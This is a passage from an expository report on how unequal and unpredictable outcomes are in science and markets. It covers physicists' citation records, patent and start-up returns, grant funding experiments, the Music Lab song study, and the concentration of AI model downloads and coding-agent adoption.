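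Writing more papers also tends to raise the citation count of a researcher's best paper, though by much more for some researchers than for others. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 needs about 100 papers for the best of them to reach 30 citations. With the same number of papers, a physicist with a Q of 10 would have about 250 citations for the best one. Doubling the number of papers would add about seven citations to the low-Q physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the high-Q physicist's.

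Q includes everything that persists about a scientist's situation, so it doesn't measure skill alone. A good institution, a large field or well-connected collaborators could all raise it, and Sinatra and colleagues could not trace where the differences come from. Cumulative advantage between people can also make the effects of early luck last. In an experiment that Wang and Barabási describe, researchers gave awards to randomly chosen Wikipedia editors, and the editors' median output rose by 60% relative to a control group. The data on Q also leave out physicists who quit after a few papers. If some left because their first papers were unlucky, early luck matters more than the data on these long careers suggest.

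Other work supports parts of the model. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) finds that the model reproduces careers in other creative fields significantly better than one with luck alone. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) agrees that Q explains differences between people, but finds that a constant Q can't account for changes within a career, such as periods when someone's works do unusually well. The timing of the best work can still be random if these periods begin at random. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers a different mechanism. Scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists, and a model based only on copying could make success completely random. The 2016 data contradict that model, but an upgraded version could also explain them. The lasting differences between scientists are therefore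 better established than the claim that scientists improve random ideas by a personal factor.

### Ex post and ex ante differences

*How much does performance differ between people?*, a 2021 review by Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd, gives extreme examples of unequal outcomes. The top 0.5% of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of the total market value. Among bestselling authors, the top 1% stay on the *New York Times* list more than 25 times as long as the median author. These are ex post differences, known only after the outcomes. Someone choosing whom to hire or fund needs the ex ante difference, which is how much more they can expect from one person than from another when they make the choice.

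Daniel's earlier *Research proposal* illustrates the distinction with Albert Einstein. We can now see that Einstein did far more for physics than most people alive at the time. It is a much stronger claim that an observer in 1900 should have expected far more from him than from a random physics graduate student.

Suppose that a great many physicists like those in the 2016 data each write one more paper. Under the Q model, the most cited 1% of these papers would receive about 10% of the citations. But if a funder knew every physicist's Q exactly and picked the top 1% of physicists, their papers would receive only about 3.1%. If the funder had to estimate Q from 20 earlier papers each, the share would fall to 2.8%, and with five papers, to 2.3%. Most of the inequality in outcomes comes from the draws of p, which no one can predict from a physicist's record.

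A similar calculation works for any lognormal outcome. If the logarithm of the outcome has standard deviation σ, and forecasts of that logarithm have correlation r with the true values, the forecasts have standard deviation rσ. We can then find the share of output that the top-rated people will produce by using rσ in place of σ in the earlier formula for the top share. Better information raises r, so the spread of forecasts depends on the forecaster as well as on the people.

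The model underestimates the error in its forecasts. Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q from each physicist's first 20 papers and used it to predict the h-index, the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each. After 40 papers, the actual value was within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of physicists, compared with about 95% expected if the model had captured all the uncertainty. Ranking physicists by Q still identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or by their best paper, and ranking them by number of papers did worst.

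### Disputes over individual impact

All these figures assign output to individuals, although most research is joint work. If a result needs both a theorist and an experimenter, giving each full credit counts it twice, and giving each half is only a convention. Lotka credited the senior author alone, while modern counts usually give every author a full paper. Wang and Barabási report that fewer than 1% of 15 million scientists published every year from 1996 to 2011, yet this group wrote or co-wrote 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of those with more than 1,000 citations. Many of those papers also had authors outside the group, so the percentages don't measure the group's share of the work.

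Checking whether the conclusions hold under a different rule for dividing credit partly answers this objection. Sinatra and colleagues used an algorithm to divide each paper's credit unequally among its authors, and the Q model still fitted with slightly different parameters. Leaving out any one collaborator also had little effect on a physicist's Q. These checks show that the pattern doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice, but they don't show that any particular way of dividing credit is correct.

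People who depend on one another can still contribute very different amounts, which weakens the objection that no individual does most of the work because top performers rely on teachers, technicians and many others. The objection is stronger when the question is what would happen without the star. Wang and Barabási describe a study of 452 prominent life scientists who died suddenly at the height of their careers. Afterwards, their frequent collaborators published much less, while newcomers published more in the field and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Judging by a star's own record can therefore lead us to underestimate how much collaborators benefit and overestimate how much the field would lose without the star.

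Citations can exaggerate differences in value. Any number of people can read the same paper, so the best paper on a topic may attract most of the citations even if the second best would have been nearly as useful. A researcher with 1,000 times as many citations as another therefore doesn't necessarily merit 1,000 times as much funding.

Many people also call impact "heavy-tailed" without giving the share held by the top performers. Daniel and Todd cite a meta-analysis of simpler jobs, such as cook and mail carrier, in which performance is thin-tailed and the top 1% of workers account for 3% to 3.7% of output. Q is lognormal, but the top 1% of physicists have 3.1% of the total Q, which is in the same range, so calling Q heavy-tailed would wrongly suggest that it is more concentrated at the top than output in those jobs.

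As with citations, the choice between a power law and a lognormal matters mainly at the very top. Combining Q with the number of papers, and allowing for the modest correlation between them, gives a σ of 0.85 for physicists' expected total citations. The top 1% of physicists then have 7% of the expected citations, and a physicist at the 99.99th percentile has about 24 times the median. Under a pure power law with α = 1, as in Lotka's law, that physicist would have 5,000 times the median. The groups differ, since Lotka included people with one paper and Sinatra and colleagues did not. But the cut-off in Lotka's own data and the lognormal fits both suggest that the tail is thinner than a pure power law's. Nobody has data comparable to these paper and citation counts on the value of a person's work to society, so a power law for that value remains a conjecture.

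### When a long search pays

80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that Todd co-founded, summarised the review in *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021). The summary recommends investing heavily in advertising and selection when performance is heavy-tailed and partly predictable, and says selection matters less when output is more equal or harder to predict. It also suggests that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply a person's expected output several times. For the physicists above, a σ of 0.85 implies that moving from the 80th to the 95th percentile roughly doubles it. A threefold increase would need an ex ante σ of about 1.4, which is possible in a broader population than established physicists but needs evidence.

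The following table uses the rσ formula to compare four hypothetical fields. The last two columns give the expected output of the top-rated candidates as a multiple of the average candidate's.

| Ex post σ | Correlation of forecast with outcome (r) | Ex ante σ | Top-rated 10% | Top-rated 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
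| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

In the third field, a long search is clearly worthwhile. Even if finding someone in the top-rated 1% took 40% of the budget, the remaining 60% would buy about 5.5 times as much output as the whole budget spent on average candidates. In the first and last fields, the same search would gain almost nothing, because the top-rated 1% produce about 1.7 times as much as average candidates, and 60% of 1.7 is about 1.

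Selection offers the same reward in these two fields, but the appropriate policies differ. In the first, people are nearly interchangeable, so an employer can hire a competent candidate quickly. In the second, a few people will do far more than the rest, but the funder can't tell who they are, and 84% of candidates will fall below the average. A funder who backs one person will usually miss the large successes. Backing ten gives an 82% chance that at least one will exceed the average, and backing many more brings the return per person closer to that average. A quick screen to remove hopeless applications may still be worthwhile.

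Searching further within a shortlist also becomes less useful as the shortlist gets stronger. Ratings among the top-rated 10% of candidates vary only about 40% as much as ratings among all applicants. A committee that spends most of its time ranking finalists may therefore gain less than one that attracts more good applicants.

Pay varies less than output among established researchers, which strengthens the case for searching for the best ones. Shockley noticed that the best-paid staff earned at most 50% to 100% more than their peers, while their output could differ by much more. If a laboratory can identify someone whose expected output is three times the average, it can pay them double the average salary and still get more output per dollar. The comparison has to use expected output because a past hit that was mostly luck would raise the salary without raising future output by nearly as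 much.

Luck accounts for a large part of a researcher's record when they have only a few papers, so a funder can start with small grants to many people and give larger ones to those who do well over several projects. Because the timing of best papers is random, age alone is a poor reason to turn someone down. On this evidence, an older physicist who keeps publishing at the same rate is as likely as before to have a high impact with each new paper.

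## Returns on patents and research grants

Citations measure attention from other researchers, but some research also earns money, which measures its value more directly. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, studied eight data sets of returns on patents, new drugs and technology start-ups. The top 10% of cases accounted for between 48% and 93% of the total returns, depending on the data set. They concluded that evaluators should not judge a technology programme badly for having many failures, and should concentrate on its few big successes.

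### The eight data sets

Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, measured value differently in each set. For patents, they surveyed and interviewed the owners of 994 inventions with German patents, 222 of which came from the United States. For university inventions, they counted royalties. For start-ups, they measured how much an investor's stake had gained or lost. For drugs, they used Henry Grabowski and John Vernon's earlier estimates of profits, discounted to each drug's launch date.

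| Data set | Cases | Top 10% hold | Tail exponent α, top quarter or so of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| German patents of US origin | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Six universities' patent licences, 1991–94 | 350–466 a year | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-ups (Venture Economics) | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Start-ups (Horsley Keogh) | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
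| Companies that went public in 1983–86 | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs, 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

Returns are least concentrated for drugs, perhaps because several patents often protect one drug. The estimates also assume the same profit margin for every drug, so if bestsellers had higher margins, returns were more concentrated than estimated.

Most of these data sets leave out the worst failures, so they understate how concentrated returns are for a funder at the start. The patent owners had all renewed their patents for the full term, at a total cost of DM 16,075 per patent, which few would do for a worthless one. The university figures cover only patents that someone licensed, and the drug figures cover only drugs that reached the market.

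Estimates for all patents are lower. *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* reports results from Pakes (1986) that the top 10% of patents accounted for 69% of the value in France, 56% in the United Kingdom and 47% in Germany. Pakes inferred values from owners' decisions to pay renewal fees. A renewal shows only that the owner thinks the patent is worth more than the fee, so this method reveals little about how much the best patents are worth.

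### Why a larger portfolio may not smooth the total

Investors usually reduce risk by holding many projects, so that good and bad results offset each other. This works poorly if returns follow a power law with α below 1, as the table suggests for patents and start-ups. The mean is then infinite, and a large portfolio's total is on average only about 1/(1 − α) times its largest return. With Harvard's α of 0.71, the total would average about 3.4 times the largest return, whether a university held 100 licensed patents or 10,000.

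The evidence for such low exponents is weaker than the evidence for concentration. Scherer and his co-authors estimated α by fitting straight lines to logarithmic plots, but the plots curved, and Clauset and colleagues later criticised the method. *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* (Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer, 1997) compared three distributions for the German patents and found that a lognormal fitted best.

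If returns are lognormal, a large enough portfolio does make the total return predictable, but it may have to be enormous. For lognormals with the same top-10% shares as in the table, the standard deviation of the total return from 100 projects is 19% of the expected total for the 1980s drugs, 30% for the Horsley Keogh start-ups and about 130% for the Harvard licences. Reducing the Harvard figure to 10% would take about 18,000 licences. Scherer and Harhoff's practical conclusion that even a large portfolio leaves substantial variability therefore holds under either distribution.

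The total return on the companies that went public can depend heavily on a single company. An investor who put $1,000 into each of the 110 would have had $534,580 at the end of 1995, 7% more than from the same money in the NASDAQ index. Three companies (Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen) accounted for 39% of that sum. The researchers' initial search had missed Microsoft, where $1,000 would have grown to $129,958. Including Microsoft raises the portfolio's lead over the index from 7% to 31%.

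### How the skew develops

The risk of failure at several stages does not by itself explain such unequal returns. Edwin Mansfield studied 16 companies and found that 57% of projects succeeded technically, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those earned an adequate return, which amounts to about 27% of all projects. Scherer and colleagues simulated projects that passed through three uncertain stages with these average probabilities, and the top 10% accounted for only 24% of the profits.

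Random growth came much closer. In another simulation, 100 equal investments grew by an average of 1% a month, with a monthly standard deviation of 18.6%, about what the researchers had measured for real companies. The top 10% held 31% of the value after two years, 49% after four and 67% after ten. Among the real companies that went public, the top 10% held 62%.

If research returns develop in this way, evaluators who judge projects early will understate how much the best ones matter and may also pick the wrong ones. The correlation between an investment's simulated value after two years and its value after ten was only 0.2. The correlation between its values after four years and after ten was 0.54.

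### Twenty risky projects and twenty safe ones

Suppose a risky programme funds 20 projects, each with a 5% chance of yielding 100 units and otherwise yielding nothing. Its expected total is 20 × 0.05 × 100 = 100 units. A safe programme funds 20 projects that are each certain to yield 4 units, for a total of 80. The risky programme yields 25% more on average, but the chance that all its projects fail is 0.95^20, or 36%. In that case, a reviewer would see 80 units from the safe programme and none from the risky one.

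An empty round is still some evidence against the risky programme. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks its hit rate is equally likely to be 5% or 2.5%. At the lower rate, its expected total would be 50, and it would yield nothing 60% of the time, compared with 36% at the higher rate. After one empty round, the reviewer should raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 60/(60 + 36), or about 63%. This modest change is a poor basis for closing the programme. If a government ran ten programmes with a hit rate of 5% and closed each one that had an empty first round, it would expect to close three or four of them by chance.

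The risky programme needs around 65 rounds, or 1,300 projects, to have a 95% chance of being ahead of the safe one. A funder can find out much sooner whether the risky programme produces any hits, since 59 projects give a 95% chance of at least one. In practice hits also vary in size, which makes the totals even harder to compare.

### The Howard Hughes comparison

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private US research organisation, funds selected biologists for about five years at a time and lets them change direction. Its first review is lenient, and researchers it drops receive two more years of funding. The R01, the standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), typically lasted three years and paid for a defined project. Its reviewers were less forgiving of failure.

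*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed in 1993–95 with 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields, who relied more on NIH grants. The HHMI investigators already had better records, averaging 8.5 papers in the top 1% by citations, against 3.7 for the prize winners.

To correct for this, the researchers estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from characteristics such as gender, type of laboratory, NIH funding and number of highly cited papers. They dropped four investigators who had no close match and 45 prize winners with very little chance of appointment, and gave more weight to the remaining prize winners who most resembled the investigators. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments. Comparing changes removes the effect of lasting differences between the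 scientists, including unmeasured ones, but it can't rule out that HHMI picked people who were about to do more adventurous work anyway.

Azoulay and colleagues estimated that HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number in the top 5% by 55% and the number in the top 1% by 97%. They also estimated a 35% increase in "flops", which they defined as papers that ranked below the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment.

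The investigators produced more flops as well as more hits, but they also published more papers overall. Using the same weighting method for all three outcomes, they published an estimated 26% more papers, 31% more flops and 94% more papers in the top 1%. Each paper was therefore only slightly more likely to flop, but about 50% more likely to be a hit. The increase in flops is also less certain than the increase in hits. When flops were instead measured as papers in the bottom quarter by citations, the estimated increase was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

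HHMI investigators and the comparison group had similar output for the first three years after appointment, and the HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. A review at year three would have found no benefit. HHMI dropped about 16% of its investigators at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. Their publications clearly affected the decision only at the second review.

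The comparison is stronger evidence for the effect of the whole HHMI package on hits than for the effect of patience alone, because HHMI also gave its investigators generous budgets. They published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. Because HHMI appoints only exceptional scientists, the results may not apply to ordinary applicants.

### How well reviewers pick hits

A risky programme is more valuable if its reviewers can identify in advance which projects are more likely to be hits. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reviews discouraging evidence on this. At one NIH institute, panel rankings of 6,873 funded grants barely predicted which would produce a paper in the top 10% by citations. Given one grant that did and one that didn't, the panel had ranked the successful one higher 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In Australia, 59% of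 620 funded grants would have missed out under some other draws of reviewers.

These studies can make reviewers look worse than they are, because a study limited to funded grants contains few of the hopeless proposals that a panel may be good at rejecting. Wang avoided this problem by following 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, choosing those with the highest average scores would have beaten a lottery by an average of 6.6 citation percentiles.

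In Wang's test, choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than a lottery. This is relevant to "golden tickets", which let one reviewer approve a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used a version since 2017. But the test can't settle whether golden tickets work, because they are meant to find rare breakthroughs and Wang compared average percentiles. Wang also used review scores instead of reviewers' actual decisions to use a ticket.

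Reviewers may also penalise risk when they decide whether to renew a grant. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 NIH grant cycles from 1980 to 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including whether a grant's papers had extreme results and whether the scientist had moved away from earlier work. The riskiest tenth of grants had renewal rates 4 to 11 percentage points lower than the safest tenth.

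Reviewers may be right to penalise risky projects somewhat, since scientists can be overconfident about their own ideas. But among renewed grants, patents cited papers from riskier projects more often, which suggests that reviewers were too strict.

### Judging a programme

A funder can count hits over a long period, using a definition chosen in advance, but reliably telling a hit rate of 5% from one of 2.5% takes nearly 400 projects, or 19 years of results at 20 projects a year. Checking more than one threshold also helps. In the HHMI study, the top 5% and the top 1% both showed gains, which makes it less likely that a few lucky papers explain the result.

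In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used a New Zealand funding lottery as a randomised trial, which removes the selection problem in the HHMI comparison. The trial had 88 researchers, too few to measure rare hits well, and followed them for an average of 3.8 years, less time than the HHMI investigators took to pull ahead.

A funder can judge the quality of its selection sooner if it keeps reviewers' scores and follows rejected applicants as well as successful ones. If rejected proposals produce as many hits elsewhere as funded ones, the reviewers are adding little. Funding some proposals below the usual cut-off gives a fairer test, because both groups then receive money. Wang describes how extra US government funds paid for 165 heart and lung research grants that would otherwise have missed the cut-off. Their citation impact per dollar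 was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants above it.

Public funders are planning more such tests. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, has set aside £49 million for 2026–2030 to study how research funding works, partly through large randomised trials. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) plans to experiment with award length, review methods and funding speed.

A funder should also measure how quickly it stops failing projects, and how many good ones it stops by mistake. Suppose each project costs 5 units to complete, including 1 unit for a first stage, and 5% of projects are hits. If a review after the first stage stops three quarters of the failures and none of the hits, the average cost per project falls from 5 units to 2.15, so the same budget buys 2.3 times as many hits. If the review also stops half of the hits because they started slowly, the budget buys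 only 22% more hits than it would with no review. If it stops more than about 60% of them, the funder would get more hits by completing every project.

The best time for that review depends on how soon reviewers can recognise good projects. *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises Laude Moonshots, a partly government-funded US programme, for running science like a start-up accelerator. The programme gives eight teams $250,000 each and six months to develop their projects before they compete for $10 million in further funding. Six months may be enough to discover that a method doesn't work, but it is far too short, on the HHMI evidence, to judge a project by the impact of its papers.

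### When "we fund hits" becomes an excuse

Any funder, including philanthropists who call their approach "hits-based giving", can respond to failed projects by saying that the hits are still to come. In the twenty-project example, a good programme has no hits in more than a third of rounds, so an unskilled funder can offer the same defence as a skilled one. A funder can also decide afterwards which projects count as hits, since every group of projects has a best one.

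The defence is credible only if the funder has made a claim that results could contradict. Before the first grant, it should state what counts as a hit, what share of projects it expects to succeed and by when. One round of 20 projects with no hits is consistent with a claimed hit rate of 5%. But at that rate, the chance of no hits in 59 projects is just under 5%, and in 100 it is 0.6%. If the funder then says that the true rate is 1%, each hit must be worth five times as much to justify the same budget, and the funder should explain why it would be.

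The record should list every project, including the failures, with the date and reason for each decision to stop. It should also estimate what the funder added to each hit, because a project that several other funders were eager to support might have succeeded without it.

A programme can take more risks without producing more high-impact research. *Funding high-risk research* (Vingre) describes an evaluation of 1000 Ideas, an Austrian programme that chooses by partial lottery among proposals its jury considers fundable. Its projects had more varied citation outcomes than conventional grants, and about a quarter of grant holders said they had missed their original objectives. This is good evidence that the programme took risks. But extra failures alone could widen the spread of citations, so the funder would have to report how many projects reached the top 1% or 5% to show that the risks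 led to more highly cited work.

Even a complete record depends on someone's judgement of which results were valuable. *New Science's Report on the NSF* (Faherty, 2026) argues that nobody can properly judge most proposed NSF reforms, partly because science has no widely accepted and rigorous measure of the quality of its output. Until such a measure exists, a funder can ask outside experts to rate its results alongside those of other programmes, without telling them who paid for which.

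## Downloads of songs and of open AI models

Returns on patents and start-ups are unequal partly because some inventions are worth far more than others. Songs and software can become very unequal in popularity even when they differ little in quality, because people tend to choose what others have already chosen. It is usually hard to tell how much of a hit's success comes from merit, since we can't see how it would have done if early users had chosen differently. In the mid-2000s, three researchers at Columbia University addressed this problem by letting the same songs gain popularity independently in several separate groups of listeners.

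### The Music Lab experiment

For their paper *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants, mostly teenagers and young adults in the United States, rated each song they played and could then download it.

An independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided everyone else among eight separate "worlds", where people also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

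The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 1,400 people in the independent group and 700 in each world. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column, and the worlds saw the most downloaded songs at the top. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give the main figures:

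| | First experiment (random grid) | Second experiment (ranked list) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini of downloads, independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini of downloads, eight worlds | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |
| Chance that a person in a world played its top song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that they played a mid-ranked song | about 7% | about 5% |

Downloads were more unequal in all 16 worlds than in the independent groups, and more unequal in every world of the second experiment than in any world of the first. If downloads were lognormal, a rise in the Gini from 0.19 to 0.50 would increase the share of the top 10% of songs from about 17% to 37%. Since 48 songs are too few to distinguish a lognormal from a power law, this is evidence that social influence concentrates success, whichever distribution downloads follow.

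Success also became less predictable. The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference between a song's share of downloads in one world and its share in another. The differences were larger than those between random halves of the independent group, who chose from the same songs without seeing download counts.

The experiment measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (Watts, The New York Times, 2007) gives the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for quality had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for downloads.

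Even perfect market research would have helped little in predicting downloads. For a world of the second experiment, a forecast based on the songs' download shares in the independent group would have had only 16% less total error than a forecast of equal shares for all 48 songs.

### How early luck grows

The process is a form of cumulative advantage, which Price proposed for citations. In the second experiment, each person downloaded 1.4 songs on average, so after 100 people, the average song in a world had about three downloads. Even if people had chosen at random, the leading song would probably have had about seven.

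That small lead then affected what later participants heard. Almost half of them played the top song, about 5% played a mid-ranked one, and about 40% of plays led to a download. At those rates, the next 100 people would add about 20 downloads to the leading song and two to a mid-ranked one. Even a mid-ranked song good enough that 80% of its listeners downloaded it would gain only four. In another world, a different song would happen to be ahead after 100 people, and that song would get the 20 downloads.

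Copying is reasonable for each listener, who can't try every song and may want to hear what others are hearing. But as Salganik and Watts point out, the more listeners rely on download counts, the less those counts reflect what they would have chosen on their own.

*Leading the Herd Astray* later tested the effect of the counts more directly. In a market with 12,207 participants, it inverted the songs' apparent popularity, so that the least popular songs seemed to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

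Copying may do less harm when people try more of the options. Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people who were mostly older and played about twice as many songs each. Downloads were about as unequal as before, but success seemed somewhat more predictable. They suspect that good songs were less likely to go unheard.

Music Lab had no advertising, radio or critics, and participants couldn't discuss the songs with each other. Salganik and colleagues therefore expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets. Their measure of quality is specific to the audience. The songs' popularity in the second experiment's independent group correlated at only 0.37 with their popularity among the older participants.

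### Model downloads on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open AI models, hosts more than two million models that anyone can download and run. The analyst firm theCUBE Research reports that, in figures up to August 2026, 1.5% of repositories (each holding one model's files) accounted for 99.2% of downloads. About 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

The first figure is so extreme partly because it includes a huge number of models that hardly anyone uses. If we leave out models with fewer than 200 downloads, the same top models make up about 10% of the remainder instead of 1.5%, and their share of downloads is nearly the same. Top shares are therefore comparable only between studies that count the same kinds of models.

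Downloads are also unequal among the most popular models. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman examined the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026. The top ten had 24.8% of the group's downloads, the top 100 had 53.4% and the top 500 had 79.1%. Friedman calls the distribution "power-law-like", but a simple power law fits only part of it. With a tail exponent of 1, the second model would have half as many downloads as the first, the third a third as many, and so on. The top 500 would then have 79%, as observed, but the top ten would have 34%. The smaller observed share for the top ten is consistent with a distribution closer to a lognormal.

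These counts include many automatic downloads, because programs often fetch a model each time they start or run a test. For example, automatic tests for vLLM, a popular program for running models, download OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses. AI World notes that some people also download a model repeatedly to raise its count.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by using Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day and dropping models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Even so, 2,875 models, about 0.15% of those on the site, accounted for 49.6% of downloads. Hugging Face (2026) attributes the same 49.6% to only 200 models. This appears to be a mistake, because the 2,875 are all the models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week.

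For some comparisons, they counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because automated downloads dominate the counts of older models. This also excludes real use of older models, so it is better for comparing new models than for measuring total use. The filter changes the ranking a lot. In Friedman's raw counts, the leader was a small model that converts sentences into numbers, with 9.1% of downloads in the group. With the filter, the leader among models created in the year to August 2025 was DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, with 2.8%.

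*Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what distinguishes popular models on Hugging Face, repeated its analysis without the top 1% of models by downloads and got nearly the same results. Its findings therefore don't depend on a few extremely popular models. But programs also download less popular models, so removing the top 1% doesn't remove all automated downloads from the data.

The leaders have also changed. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads, according to Longpre and colleagues. Their share then fell sharply as thousands of independent developers adapted image generators, and downloads became less concentrated. Concentration rose again in 2025, when the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen reached 14% of downloads of recent models. Developers can lose an early lead when a new kind of model appears.

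### Coding agents on GitHub

A few products account for most adoption of coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks by themselves. These agents often leave traces in a project's files or record of changes. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched for traces of 54 agents in 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By February 2026, 26,883 projects had traces of at least one agent. Five agents accounted for more than 80% of all adoptions, and two of them, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot, for over half.

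The 80% figure depends on an assumption by Robbes and colleagues that most AGENTS.md files, in which programmers write instructions for agents, were for OpenAI's Codex. Codex was the first agent to use these files, but several others now read them too, and Robbes and colleagues call their estimate for Codex very rough. A third of the adopting projects used more than one agent, so choosing a popular agent does not always mean rejecting the others.

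The ranking of coding agents depends on what researchers count. Copilot appeared in the most projects, 13,890. But *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports about 4.4 million traces of Codex, 3.0 million of Claude Code and 626,000 of Copilot from an October 2025 search of all of GitHub. Agents leave different kinds of traces, and users can turn some traces off. A count of projects also gives the same weight to a team that tried an agent once and a team that uses it for everything.

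Adoptions are not independent judgements of quality either. All 48 projects in the sample that belong to ioBroker, a home-automation organisation, use agents, which may well reflect a single decision. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot, so it has a commercial reason to use it. Quality probably matters too, since adoption accelerated in early 2026, soon after the release of more capable models.

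### What popularity shows about quality

Popular models are usually good, but they are often not the best available. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) tested more than 2,000 models from four families. Each family consists of an original model and versions that other developers have trained further, and all models in a family cost the same to run. The best of the popular official versions scored 11 to 18 percentage points higher than a randomly chosen model from the same family. A user who knows nothing else about the models is therefore much better off with the popular choice.

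However, these official versions ranked between about 30th and 62nd within their families. The best model in each family scored between 0.8 and 14 points higher overall. In one family, a rarely downloaded version scored 96.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 83.2% for the popular one. Picking the highest of several hundred scores on one test favours models that scored well by chance, so luck may explain the smallest gains, but the largest are too big for that. Over 90% of the better models had no documentation of their particular strengths, so users were unlikely to find them.

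A model's popularity ranking also depends on the measure used. Hugging Face users can "like" a model as well as download it, and theCUBE Research found that only one model was in both the top 25 by downloads during 2026 and the top 25 by likes. Likes tend to follow major launches, while downloads depend more on continued use, including automated use.

Popularity can make software more useful, because a widely used tool attracts add-ons, guides and compatible products. By 2026, developers had published 151,448 models based on Qwen's, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. They added 180 to 210 a day through the first seven months of the year. This steady growth is better evidence of lasting usefulness than a burst of downloads at launch, but Qwen's existing popularity may explain part of the growth.

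A single launch is like a single Music Lab world, so the Music Lab results suggest how much we can learn from one. A song picked at random from the 48 had about a 10% chance of being among the five best. Each of those five had a 50% chance of finishing in the top five, so on average 2.5 of the five hits were among the best. Knowing that a song was a hit therefore raises the chance that it was one of the best from 10% to 50%. If the song wasn't a hit, the chance falls only to about 6%, because 2.5 of the 43 other songs were also among the best. A failed launch is thus very weak evidence against a product, and a successful one still leaves a lot of doubt about its quality.

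A song's success in one market barely helped to predict its success in another. Salganik and Watts used songs' shares of downloads in the older participants' worlds to forecast their shares in the second experiment. The error was only 2% smaller than if they had assumed equal shares for all songs. Forecasts in the other direction were 3% worse than assuming equal shares.

Averaging over many launches gives a much clearer result. Songs' average ranks across the eight worlds of the first experiment had a correlation of 0.93 with their average ranks across the eight worlds of the second. Companies can rarely launch a product eight times, but they can offer it to several separate groups of users who don't see how popular it is in the other groups.

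They can also measure what people do after trying a product. In the second experiment, 40% of plays led to a download in the worlds and 38% in the independent group, so the counts mainly affected which songs people tried. This share also closely matched a song's average star rating. MIT News reports that researchers at the MIT Media Laboratory later found a clear indicator of quality in the Music Lab data. A comparable measure for a coding agent would be the share of people who keep using it after a trial, preferably with the agent assigned at random.

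Users can often test the quality of AI models directly. Kahana and colleagues developed a search method that gives every model the same few questions, quickly drops the weak models and tests the strongest with the remaining questions. With an average of 50 questions per model, the model it chose ranked on average between about second and fourth in its family, well above the popular official versions.

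## Use of AI assistants and coding agents

Download counts are a poor measure of how much each person uses a tool. The companies that run AI assistants and coding agents keep more detailed records, including what people use the tools for and how many tokens each person uses. A small share of tasks and a small share of people account for much of the use, though the degree of concentration depends on what the analyst counts. The heaviest users don't necessarily produce the most. The most detailed evidence on this comes from the software company JetBrains, where token use was a poor guide to an engineer's output.

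### Concentration across tasks

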